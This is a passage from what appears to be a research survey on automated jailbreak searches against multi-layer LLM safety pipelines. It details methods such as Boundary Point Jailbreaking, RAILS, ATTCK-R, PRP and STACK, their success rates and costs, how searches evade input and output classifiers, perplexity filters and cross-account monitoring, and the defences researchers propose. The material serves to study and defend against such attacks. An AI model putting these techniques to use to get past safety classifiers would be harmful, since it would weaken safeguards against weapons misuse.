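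An attack with a library of tactics relies on fewer assumptions about the system. Its author knows which tactics have worked on other models but not which will work here, so the program uses its queries to choose and adapt them. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, groups such programs by what they keep for reuse. Some keep strategies, memories or toolboxes, and others keep whole attack algorithms. According to the study, these collections record what worked but do not explicitly record the conditions under which it worked. A tactic that worked before may therefore fail on a new pipeline, and the program will have no record of why.

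A generic search, which receives only a success or failure signal, needs the most queries but depends least on what people already know. If it uses a language model to write its prompts, however, it may propose known tactics without being given a library of them, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of jailbreaks.

### Learning from refusals alone

An attacking program can learn about a pipeline even if the pipeline gives no reasons for its refusals. Suppose the attacker thinks a refusal is equally likely to be a reaction to either certain words or the meaning of the request. A paraphrase without those words would get through 80% of the time if the pipeline reacts to words, but only 10% of the time if it reacts to meaning. If the pipeline refuses the paraphrase, the probability that it reacts to meaning rises from 50% to 82%. A refusal of another, independently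 written paraphrase raises it to 95%. The attacker then has a good reason to stop changing individual words, even though it has never seen the filter.

An attacker model can write down an explanation like this and revise it as replies come in. A genetic search holds information about the defences only implicitly, in the prompts it has kept, which share whatever features helped earlier prompts get through.

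An attacker can draw the wrong conclusions from its queries, particularly if it can't tell which layer blocked a prompt. A prompt that gets past the input classifier for the first time but fails at the target model looks the same as one the classifier blocked, so the search may discard its best lead. The search may also keep a change that had no effect for many rounds because it happened to coincide with a success.

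*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacking program can gain from learning only whether a service allowed or blocked its requests. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The program chose how to present the requests from a short, fixed list of options. It used Thompson sampling, which estimates how often each option succeeds and usually picks those that look best while still testing the uncertain ones. Its attack success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same presentation. Choosing from a short list is much easier than inventing a new prompt, so this result does not show that allow-or-block verdicts are enough for an open-ended search.

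### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

The UK AI Security Institute tested an open-ended search under nearly the worst conditions for an attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an attack that receives one bit per query, which indicates whether a classifier flagged the exchange. The attack has no scores or gradients, and to get past the classifier it starts from random text, not a human-written jailbreak.

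Such a search faces both of the difficulties described above. On a strict classifier every early candidate fails, and on an easier test most candidates get the same verdict. Davies and colleagues express the problem with a result from evolutionary theory, the Price equation. Let $f$ be the success rate of a candidate and $w$ the relative weight that selection gives it, scaled to average 1. The improvement in average success from selection alone is then

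$$\Delta\bar f = \mathrm{Cov}(f, w)$$

If all the candidates do equally badly, the covariance is zero and the search drifts at random. Boundary Point Jailbreaking contributes a way to choose tests whose yes-or-no results still distinguish between candidates.

In November 2025 the researchers used it against two deployed safeguards for biological misuse: the Constitutional Classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier of GPT-5. The resulting jailbreaks were universal and worked on questions not used in the search. The researchers graded answers to these new questions for specific technical details. On Claude, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% when they also used basic methods, such as asking again, to get fuller answers. On GPT-5 it rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages are not attack success rates, because they cover only replies that contained text and would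 be lower if blocked and refused attempts counted as zero.

The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against the Constitutional Classifiers, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's classifier. It needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat a simple classifier that the researchers made by prompting a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. The tests differed in other ways too, but the stronger safeguards seem to have made the search more than twenty times longer without stopping it. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent or less, so money was hardly an obstacle.

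Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no automated attack that had beaten its input classifier without starting from human examples. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports later tests in which the attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models.

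The result is limited evidence about whole pipelines. Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the target model's own refusals, so the generic search had to defeat only the classifiers. They also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they did not study classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot at random. Developing the method took months. Experienced engineers who tried to implement it from the paper needed to do substantial further research, because the paper leaves out details that would help an attacker.

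Davies and colleagues advise defenders to look for suspicious patterns across large batches of queries, because they think checks on single exchanges are unlikely to stop this kind of attack completely. They also recommend analysing traffic both as it arrives and afterwards, and designing the system to withstand some individual failures. Both companies replicated the attack and began developing mitigations. Anthropic's preliminary tests suggested that activation probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, and that training a classifier on successful attack strings may help it detect new ones. Anthropic also found that choosing randomly between two similar classifiers for each query may improve robustness, even if the attack can beat either one alone. This is probably because random switching makes the feedback noisier, since a different verdict may come from the change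 of classifier rather than the change to the prompt.

### Concealing which layer refused

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. For example, the target model could write the refusal when a classifier flags a request, so that the wording does not reveal which layer acted. They also recommend running every request through every layer, even after an early one has flagged it, because a quick refusal suggests that the input classifier blocked the request.

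They do not measure how much computation it takes to run the remaining layers after an early refusal. Few requests in ordinary traffic should need this, but an attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of bad requests could make the extra computation significant. Delaying early refusals would take less computation. *Mirage* (2026) uses delays to prevent a different leak, in which fast responses reveal that a server has recently processed the same text. It serves the stored result but holds the response back until it looks like a slow one. A pipeline could probably do the same with refusals, although people whose honest requests it blocked would still have to wait.

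Streaming makes it harder to hide which layer blocked a request. If the output classifier stops an answer after the user has started reading it, the interruption shows that the input classifier and the target model let the request through. To hide this, the operator would have to hold back the whole answer until the classifier had checked it, and every user would wait longer for the first word. Uniform refusals also have a drawback for honest users, who cannot tell whether to rephrase the question or report a faulty filter.

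Even if all refusals are identical, an attacker still learns one bit of information, which is whether the request succeeded. In the attack on Claude, Davies and colleagues first dealt with the target model's own refusals, then inferred the classifier's verdict from whether the system refused. Uniform wording would probably not have stopped them. It also doesn't stop an attacker who develops a jailbreak on a substitute pipeline and sends only the finished version. McKenzie and colleagues had some success with such an attack, using about 40 queries to the real target for each request.

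### Keeping the classifiers private

A substitute is more useful to an attacker if it resembles the real system. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to offer their safety classifiers, or close relatives of them, as separate services or downloadable models. They also suggest training classifiers on private data or building them from models that outsiders cannot obtain. Withholding classifiers would make it harder for smaller companies, which rely on published guard models and moderation services, to protect their products, and for researchers to study how such safeguards fail.

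An attacker can build an imitation of a system's guardrails even when access is restricted. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained a surrogate on the observed behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The surrogate's rule matching rate, a measure of its agreement with the original guardrails, exceeded 0.92 for less than $85 in queries. Despite this high average agreement, a jailbreak that works on the surrogate may still fail on the original, because successful jailbreaks depend on the unusual cases where a classifier makes mistakes. But the attacker can query the surrogate without limit, and the operator of the real system never sees those queries.

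### Monitoring across queries and accounts

A long search on the real system leaves a record. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so an account with one flagged request in ten would have 200 times the average flag rate. Davies and colleagues say that repeated flags would probably lead to a ban on a standard account, and McKenzie and colleagues expected the same for their search against Claude Opus 4 if Anthropic had not approved it. A ban on one account ends the search only if the attacker has no others. If half of 660,000 queries drew a flag and the operator banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. At one dollar each to set up, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries.

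An operator can respond by linking accounts that seem to belong together, but attackers try to prevent this. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this problem in the case of attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers. It cites reports from Anthropic that such attackers used many accounts in different locations, and concludes that existing defences based on batches of queries probably detect attacks only after they have happened. By then the attacker may already have what they wanted, but the operator can still close the accounts and retrain the classifier on the prompts.

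Most of the recent experiments on query histories concern decomposition attacks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for these attacks and describes stateful defences, which consider earlier requests as well as the current one, as a promising countermeasure. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a detector for mixed traffic in which the operator cannot tell which user sent which request. The detector did better than three alternatives. One of these, a monitor that examined a window of recent requests, wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic.

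An attack can be hard to detect even within a single conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor added up signs of harm after each turn in 6,000 conversations. It missed 2,220 of the 2,526 that ended in a successful jailbreak and raised false alarms in 15.1% of the others, so it was slightly more likely to flag a conversation without a successful jailbreak than one with it. The attacks used personas and role play, and each message looked polite when the monitor scored it.

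Sun and colleagues give the strongest argument against relying on histories alone. They consider an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request would provide but cannot tell which accounts are pooling their answers. If attackers and honest users look the same to it, and the attacker gets one try at each part of a task, the lowest possible ASR on the least protected task is

$$\text{ASR}^* = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

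Here $B$ is the expected number of harmless requests the monitor blocks, and $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In their data, $D$ was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities, or 17.5%. If the operator accepts blocking only 1% of these requests, the formula gives an ASR of about 94%.

Retries make the attacker's position stronger. If a task has $k$ parts, the monitor admits each attempt with probability $r$, and the attacker gets $R$ independent attempts at each part, the chance of obtaining them all is

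$$\left[1-(1-r)^R\right]^k$$

If each attempt at a part has a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting all four parts is about 6% with one attempt per part and 88% with five. Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defence and one using an adapted version of TwinGate. None stopped the attacks while blocking no more than 1% of harmless requests for the same capabilities and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

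These results do not carry over directly to a search like Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The parts of a decomposed task look harmless one by one, and an attacker may need only a handful of them. An automated search against a strict classifier has to submit many prompts that the classifier recognizes as harmful, which gives a monitor far more evidence. In both cases, it is hard to tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Sun and colleagues show that a monitor can work well if honest users keep recognizable accounts and attacks come from new ones, because it can then be stricter with newcomers. They recommend linking identities reliably or making new ones harder to create. These measures make a long search harder, but they also reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users. They do little against an attacker who has prepared a jailbreak elsewhere and needs only a few dozen queries,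 because such a short history may contain no pattern to detect.

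## Searching for a prompt that every layer admits

Nearly all automated attacks run the same loop. The program proposes one or more candidate prompts, sends them to the target and scores what comes back. It then selects the most promising candidates, changes them to make new ones, and repeats until a candidate succeeds or the query budget runs out. Boundary Point Jailbreaking follows this loop with a single bit as its score.

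Attackers who can see the target model's output probabilities usually have a finer score. They choose an opening $y$ with which a compliant reply might begin, and look for a prompt $q'$ that makes this opening as probable as possible:

$$\log \Pr(y \mid q') = \sum_k \log \Pr(y_k \mid q', y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$th token of the opening. The calculation takes little compute because the model does not have to write a whole answer. But a high score does not guarantee success, because a model may open with agreement and then refuse, as Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*.

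A judge that reads the whole reply avoids this problem but takes more computation. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that graded replies from 0 (a full refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). A reply with a few useful fragments scored 1 or 2, which distinguished it from a refusal and let the program build on the prompt that produced it. A smaller judge screened out plain refusals first, which saved calls to the larger one.

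### What the main methods change

Most current attacks descend from a handful of methods that researchers published in 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Year | What each step changes | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | 2023 | Tokens in a string added to the request | Gradients and output probabilities |
| Best-of-N | 2024 | The surface of the text, through small random edits | Whether a reply counts as a success |
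| PAIR | 2023 | The whole prompt, which an attacker model rewrites | The reply and a judge's verdict on it |
| TAP | 2023 | Several rewrites of a prompt, as branches of a tree | The same, plus an evaluator that compares branches |
| AutoDAN | 2023 | A population of fluent prompts | Output probabilities |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2024 | A grid of prompts of different kinds | A score for each candidate |

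GCG uses the gradient to estimate which token substitutions would raise the score. It runs the model on a sample of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Because it needs the weights, outsiders can use it only on open models. Researchers now use it mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Its results depend heavily on the target. In figures that Nurlanov and colleagues compiled, its ASR was 90.2% on Vicuna, 43.9% on Llama 2 and 9.0% on Llama 3.

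Best-of-N makes no use of partial progress. It sends many random variants of a request and stops when one works. If each variant succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.004$, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 250 tries and 98% after 1,000. Each extra layer can reduce $p$, and the attacker then needs proportionally more tries. The formula overestimates this chance when $p$ is an average across requests, since some requests have almost no chance of success and repeating them achieves little. Xu and colleagues ran Best-of-N on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Its success rate averaged about 18%, ranging from 42.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo down to 3.5% on o1-mini.

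PAIR uses an attacker model to rewrite the prompt after reading the target's reply. TAP has the attacker model write several versions at each step, and an evaluator prunes the weaker branches so the remaining queries go to the better ones. Both are still standard baselines, and the attacker-model search in the seven-layer study by Alotaibi and Ahmed works much like PAIR. In tests by Xu and colleagues, PAIR averaged about 50% attack success on the same ten models. It used about two and a half times as many tokens as Best-of-N on the model where they measured token use.

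Xu and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success a defence removes. LlamaGuard removed 98% of Best-of-N's success on one target and 100% on another, but only 25% and 0% of PAIR's. Best-of-N had succeeded on only 11% of requests against the second target, so there was little for the guard to remove. Best-of-N's random edits leave the request recognizable, while rewriting, which PAIR uses, can hide the request's purpose, as it did from the guard model in the seven-layer study. A classifier that read the target's internal state was more effective against PAIR, removing 96% to 97% of its success.

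### Populations and grids

A genetic search keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the better ones into new candidates, and makes random changes, called mutations. AutoDAN applied this to jailbreaks in 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote their own version for their 2026 study. Each of their candidates is a sequence of sentences from a fixed pool of 30, followed by the forbidden request, and a mutation replaces, inserts or drops a sentence. The search can therefore find new combinations of sentences but can't write new ones, and much of the knowledge about jailbreaks that it uses is in the pool from the start.

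Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues use human ideas to guide an evolutionary search in which a language model mutates the prompts. The model receives earlier candidates with their scores and the judge's reasons, then writes a new candidate using one of five strategies. The researchers prepared nine strategies and kept the five that did best in a trial, because the other four added nothing and sometimes made the results worse.

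Populations tend to fill up with near-copies of the first candidate that does well. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues counter this in the selection step. They group earlier candidates by score and choose group $i$, whose score is $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The first term favours high scores, more strongly when $\tau$ is small. The second gives each of the $K$ groups a minimum chance, so the program still sometimes picks the weaker ones. On gpt-oss-120b, the strongest open model tested, the search obtained a nearly complete harmful answer for 40% of the 50 requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 attempts and 90% within 100. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on every request within 10 attempts.

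Quality-diversity search goes further and makes variety part of the goal. Its usual form, MAP-Elites, comes from a 2015 paper by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. The tester chooses features that describe a candidate, such as its style and the kind of harm it aims at, and divides them into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. In each round the program picks a candidate from the grid at random, modifies it, scores the result $x'$ and works out which cell $d(x')$ it belongs to. If $f$ is the score and $A[z]$ the current occupant of cell $z$, the rule is

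$$A[d(x')] \leftarrow x' \quad\text{if } A[d(x')] \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f(A[d(x')])$$

A new candidate competes only with others of its kind, so a very successful type of attack cannot push out the rest.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) brought this method to language models. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to strategies rather than wording, which makes the search space smaller. It labels each cell of its grid with a strategy and an encoding, which helps a defender sort the findings. But a grid limits variety to features that someone thought of in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and instead groups prompts into species by similarity. It argues that a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one family of attacks.

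When a system has several safety layers, keeping a varied set of prompts may help even a tester who wants only one success. The only type of prompt that the input classifier admits may be one that scores poorly against the target, and an ordinary search population may have lost that type before the tester needs it.

### From one condition to several

Against a bare model, the attacker looks for the prompt with the most harmful answer. Filters turn this into a constrained search. In the notation of the pipeline formula, the attacker wants to find

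$$\max_{q'} H(q_0, m(q')) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\text{in}}(q')<t_{\text{in}},\;\; f_{\text{out}}(m(q'))<t_{\text{out}}$$

Layers that change what the model writes, such as a system prompt that encourages refusal, alter the answer and therefore the score, rather than imposing a separate condition.

Alotaibi and Ahmed built their search around this distinction. They checked every candidate against the low-compute filters and probes, and included the layers that affect generation in the score. Running the eight-billion-parameter guard model on every candidate would have taken too much compute, so they ran it at intervals on the best unchecked candidates and chose the final prompt only from those it had admitted. Searching under such constraints can defeat a layer that seems accurate. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts the search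 had adapted to it.

The program also needs a rule for candidates that break a constraint. It could simply discard them. It could instead subtract a penalty from their scores, an approach that Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, write as maximizing

$$\alpha H - \beta D$$

where $H$ is the harmfulness of the reply, $D$ is how detectable the attack is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Their program never computes these quantities. The formula guided the instructions that they wrote for the attacker model.

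Alotaibi and Ahmed used neither rule. Their search keeps the scores of blocked candidates but ranks every admitted candidate above every blocked one, using scores only to order candidates within each group. Blocked candidates can still become parents, but the program cannot return one as its final answer.

### A population of five

An invented example shows the difference. Each candidate prompt has a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the filter blocks it at 50 or more. Its usefulness score, on the same scale, measures how much of the forbidden answer the target would give if the prompt reached it. To succeed, the attack must find a candidate that passes the filter and has a usefulness of at least 60. For simplicity, a child's scores are the averages of its parents' scores.

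| Candidate | Suspicion | Usefulness | Verdict | Score with a penalty of 30 | Rank with admitted candidates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | Admitted | 12 | 1 |
| B | 56 | 80 | Blocked | 50 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Blocked | 60 | 2 |
| D | 90 | 70 | Blocked | 40 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 40 | Blocked | 10 | 5 |

If the program discards blocked candidates, it loses B and C and keeps only A. Combining A with itself gives A again, so the search depends entirely on mutation. If a mutation adds at most 5 points of usefulness, the program needs at least ten improvements to get from 12 to 60, and the filter must admit the candidate after each one.

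With a penalty of 30, the three best candidates are C, B and D, all blocked. Their children have a suspicion of at least 56, so the search improves prompts that will never get through. A penalty of 100 puts the candidates in the same order as the admitted-first rule, but it makes the scores of the four blocked candidates negative. A program that picks parents in proportion to their scores would then in effect discard those four. The right penalty depends on the scale of the scores, which the attacker may not know in advance.

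Under the admitted-first rule, A can breed with the two best blocked candidates, B and C. A and C produce a child with a suspicion of 50, which the filter narrowly blocks. A and B produce a child with a suspicion of 38 and a usefulness of 46, which the filter admits, and this child becomes the new leader. Pairing it with B, which is still in the population, gives a suspicion of 47 and a usefulness of 63, so the attack succeeds in two rounds.

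Real prompts do not average this neatly, and combining two good ones often produces a worse prompt than either, but the loss of variety still occurs. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose their rule because discarding blocked candidates would make the population collapse early against a filter that admits little, and would understate what an attacker can reach. A tester who discards them may conclude that the filter is strong when the search has only run out of candidates to work with.

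The admitted-first rule also depends on knowing how useful a blocked candidate would have been. Alotaibi and Ahmed could calculate this because their search had access to the target model's probabilities even when a filter blocked the prompt. An outsider attacking a commercial pipeline gets no answer to a prompt that the input classifier stops, so B, C, D and E in the toy population would look the same. Keeping them would preserve some variety, but the program would have no basis for ranking B above E. To get around this, an attacker needs separate access to the target model or a substitute for it.

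### Why fluent text passes a likelihood filter

The likelihood filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked every prompt with a machine-made suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The reason is that a likelihood filter measures perplexity, which for a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

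GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the target's reply, regardless of how well they follow one another. Very few token sequences resemble language, so the string it finds is nearly always improbable text. The perplexity filter measures only how predictable the wording is, so a prompt written in ordinary sentences has a normal perplexity whatever its purpose.

A filter that averages over the whole prompt can still miss a short machine-made string in a long text. Suppose ordinary text has an average log-probability of −3 per token (a perplexity of about 20) and the string has −9 (about 8,100). If 20 tokens of the string follow 100 tokens of ordinary text, the overall average is −4 and the perplexity is only about 55, which a real user's prompt might well reach. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore computed the likelihood over a short moving window, which picks out the string wherever it appears.

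The genetic search did not have to adapt to this filter because every sentence in its pool was already fluent. The suffix attack reused one precomputed suffix unchanged, so the perfect block rate is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop token searches that produce many different strings.

### A search that starts from noise

Nurlanov and colleagues introduced one such search, RAILS, in January 2026. It starts with random tokens after the forbidden request, swaps tokens at random, and keeps the best-scoring version from each batch. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, attacker model or prompt library. Its score gives the most weight to matching the tokens of the agreeing opening in order, because a model that starts differently will not return to that opening.

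RAILS also stores every candidate it scores. When the search ends, it takes some of the best-scoring candidates and others from different stages of the search, tries them on the model it was optimizing against, and has a judge pick those that produced a harmful answer. It includes some candidates with worse scores because the very best are often near-copies of one another and fail together.

RAILS had an ASR of 90.2% on Llama 2, 92.7% on Llama 3 and 100% on Vicuna, Qwen and Baichuan2, all fairly old models with seven or eight billion parameters. These percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, so a gap of a few points probably represents only one or two requests. GCG's 43.9% on Llama 2 is not directly comparable, because RAILS also had a store of candidates and a judge to choose among them. Without these, and with equal computation, RAILS reached 42% and GCG 45%, which is no clear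 difference. Choosing from the stored candidates raised RAILS's ASR to 78%, even when it submitted only one prompt per request. RAILS's random search therefore did about as well as GCG's gradient search, and most of the improvement came from checking which high-scoring candidates worked.

Nurlanov and colleagues sorted the tactics in the successful strings into six known kinds: role play, attempts to override instructions, imitation of code, technical jargon, unusual formatting and obscured language. Unusual formatting and attempts to override instructions were the most common. RAILS has no attacker model that could have supplied these tactics from its training data, so they must have come from the targets' responses. This is good evidence that a search can find known kinds of jailbreak without a description of them.

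These results are weaker evidence about why the strings work. The strings are fragments rather than sentences, so a researcher who knows the usual tactics may see one in a string that succeeds for another reason. Nurlanov and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some changes carry over to other models better than others do. The search also relies partly on human knowledge, since people discovered that a reply that opens by agreeing tends to lead to a harmful answer.

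RAILS also weakens the case for likelihood filters. Against a filter strict enough to reject 5% of real users' prompts, it still had an ASR of 38% on Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG. Rejecting that many legitimate prompts would be hard to justify in most products. One likely reason RAILS does better than GCG is that it has many different candidates to choose from, some less improbable than others.

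The search takes a lot of computation. A first success on Llama 2 took 173 rounds on average, or about 177,000 scored candidates, although Vicuna took only 12 rounds. The search also requires output probabilities, which a guarded commercial system is unlikely to reveal in full. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore optimized strings on several open models at once and sent the results to closed ones. This is easier without gradients, because the open models don't have to share a tokenizer. The best success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. No single combination of source models achieved all three, and the one that did best on GPT-4 Turbo reached only 61.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The closed models are old, and the study tested no input or output filters apart from the likelihood filter, so we can't infer how often a string from RAILS would get through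 a full pipeline.

### Searching through a conversation

A candidate prompt can also be a whole conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues evolve simulated dialogues, including invented replies from the model, and send each one in a single query that ends with the harmful request. They compared three ways of presenting the same material to four open models. The final request alone drew a nearly complete harmful answer in 37.5% of cases, compared with 73.5% when the whole dialogue was run together as one message and 97.5% when it was sent as separate turns.

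The comparison favours the last form, because the search had selected dialogues that worked in that form. A service that stores its own record of the conversation, and does not let users supply the model's side, would prevent attacks in that form but not those sent as a single message. When the researchers sent 40 of the most harmful attacks unchanged to commercial models, 70% succeeded on GPT-5 but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7.

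ATTCK-R, which Rahman and colleagues published in October 2026, holds a real conversation and can go back when it fails. After each reply, the attacker model updates a written summary of the situation, including how cooperative the target seems, what information is still missing and which tactics it has tried. It plans several turns ahead and draws on a library of tactics. After each conversation, the program adds new tactics from successes and notes on what failed to the library, which later attacks also use. The number of new tactics soon levelled off.

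Many earlier multi-turn attacks restart after a failure, and this wastes partial progress much as discarding blocked candidates does. ATTCK-R looks for an earlier turn from which to continue. If $\rho_i$ is its estimate of the progress made by turn $i$ and $r_i$ its estimate of the target's cooperation, the turn to return to is

$$t^* = \arg\max_{i<t}\ \rho_i \quad\text{subject to } r_i \ge \epsilon$$

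This is another constrained search, for the most advanced point at which the target was still cooperative enough to continue. In practice, a language model reads the conversation, chooses the turn, and suggests what went wrong after it.

Rahman and colleagues tested ATTCK-R on eight open models and GPT-5.5, each with the same safety instructions in its system prompt. These instructions lowered the average attack success rate of GALA, an earlier multi-turn attack, from 89.6% to 60.8%. With them in place, ATTCK-R reached 70.6% and the next-best attack, X-Teaming, reached 67.2%. Adding the tactic library raised ATTCK-R's success rate the most, while going back to an earlier turn mainly increased the number of successful attacks per hour. ATTCK-R used about 53,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 32,000 for GALA.

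Some of the differences are too small to be reliable. The researchers estimate that judge errors could move an ASR by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and they state that all the gaps they report are larger. But on GPT-5.5, ATTCK-R beat GALA by only 2 points on HarmBench, a standard set of forbidden requests, and it tied with X-Teaming on one of the Llama models. Most of the attacker models the researchers tried refused to write attacks, and only the Qwen-3 family wrote them consistently.

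Rahman and colleagues added only one layer, a system prompt, and restrict their claims to that case. In the seven-layer study, a similar prompt cut the attacker model's success rate from 22% to 7% but had no effect on the genetic search, so the protection depends on the search method. Classifiers around the target could hinder ATTCK-R more than a prompt does, because ATTCK-R estimates progress and cooperation from partial answers, which the classifiers would replace with a standard refusal. Each time ATTCK-R returns to an earlier turn, it also creates another conversation with the same beginning, and an operator who compares conversations could look for these repeats.

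## Attacking the layers in turn, all together, or through a substitute

A prompt has to get past every layer of a pipeline to succeed, but an attacker doesn't have to work on all the layers at once. Suppose a pipeline has three layers, and each admits one random prompt in 100, independently of the others. A random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, so an attacker who submits random prompts needs about 1,000,000 tries. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in total.

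If layer $i$ admits a random candidate with probability $p_i$, the expected numbers of tries are

$$N_{\text{joint}} = \prod_i \frac{1}{p_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{staged}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fourth layer of the same kind would raise the joint figure to 100 million and the staged figure to 400.

The lower figure holds only if the attacker can tell which layer refused a candidate, because otherwise it doesn't know when to move on to the next layer. The separate solutions also have to fit into one prompt without interfering with each other. If a set of finished parts works in combination with probability $c$, the attacker needs $1/c$ sets on average, and the expected total rises to $300/c$ tries. With $c = 0.1$ that is 3,000 tries, still far fewer than a million. Dividing the work would bring no advantage if $c$ fell to about 0.0003.

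Real layers are not independent. Those that share weaknesses let through many of the same inputs, which makes a joint search easier than the product of their individual pass rates implies. Real attackers also do not search blindly. The advantage of attacking the layers in turn therefore has to be measured by experiment.

### A precursor for output guards

*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) presented an early attack of this kind, on pipelines with a target model and a guard model that read only the response. Gradient methods such as GCG could not be applied directly to the two models together, because the guard judges a complete answer, which the target model writes by choosing one token at a time. A small change to the prompt either alters a choice or leaves it the same, so there is no usable gradient from the guard's verdict back to the prompt.

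PRP gets around this by dividing the problem in two. It searches for a string that makes the guard model judge almost any response harmless, then constructs a prompt that gets the target model to include that string in its answer. This prompt is combined with an existing jailbreak, which elicits the harmful content.

The two parts of the attack conflict to some extent. If a string of length $L$ fools the guard with probability $a(L)$ and the target model reproduces it correctly with probability $b(L)$, the attack gets past the guard with probability roughly $a(L)\,b(L)$. In tests by Mangaokar and colleagues, longer strings fooled the guard more often but the target model reproduced them less reliably, so an intermediate length worked best.

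When Vicuna-33B guarded the smaller model Guanaco-13B, GCG's success rate fell from 88% to 14%. PRP raised it to 91%, using random changes rather than gradients to find a string that fools the guard. PRP also worked when the attacker had no access to the guard and prepared the string on four open models instead. When GPT-3.5 guarded Llama-2-70B, PRP raised the success rate of a persuasion attack from 0% to 80%.

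These rates are probably too high, because Mangaokar and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list. An incoherent or useless answer would pass that test. PRP also has no way to get past an input classifier, which McKenzie and colleagues argue could easily block its prompts.

### The pipelines that STACK had to beat

STACK, which McKenzie and colleagues first released in June 2025, extends the idea to pipelines with a classifier on each side of the target model. They built several pipelines around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and used the same model for the input and output classifiers in each pipeline. All the classifiers were smaller than the target, as an operator would probably want for speed and cost. To compare the pipelines fairly, the researchers set each one to refuse 15% of benign queries, with the refusals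 split as evenly as possible between the two classifiers.

They first tried three existing attacks. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques from social science, ReNeLLM rewrites it and embeds it in another task, and Best-of-N makes random edits to it. The table gives the attacks' success rates on ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no innocent use.

| Classifiers around Qwen3-14B | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
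|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B with instructions and examples | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions and examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest classifier was Gemma 2, a general chat model that the researchers had not trained for the task. It did better than ShieldGemma, a specialized guard model built from the same base. WildGuard, another specialized guard, did not stop ReNeLLM at all on these requests.

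On StrongREJECT, a broader set of harmful requests, PAP succeeded against the Gemma 2 pipeline 12% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many of those requests could have a legitimate purpose, which makes it easier for persuasive rewording to look harmless. Without classifiers, PAP succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests but only 65% of StrongREJECT requests, so the pipeline's stronger defense on ClearHarm came from its classifiers, which were better at recognizing those requests.

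None of the three attacks used any feedback from the classifiers.

### STACK, stage by stage

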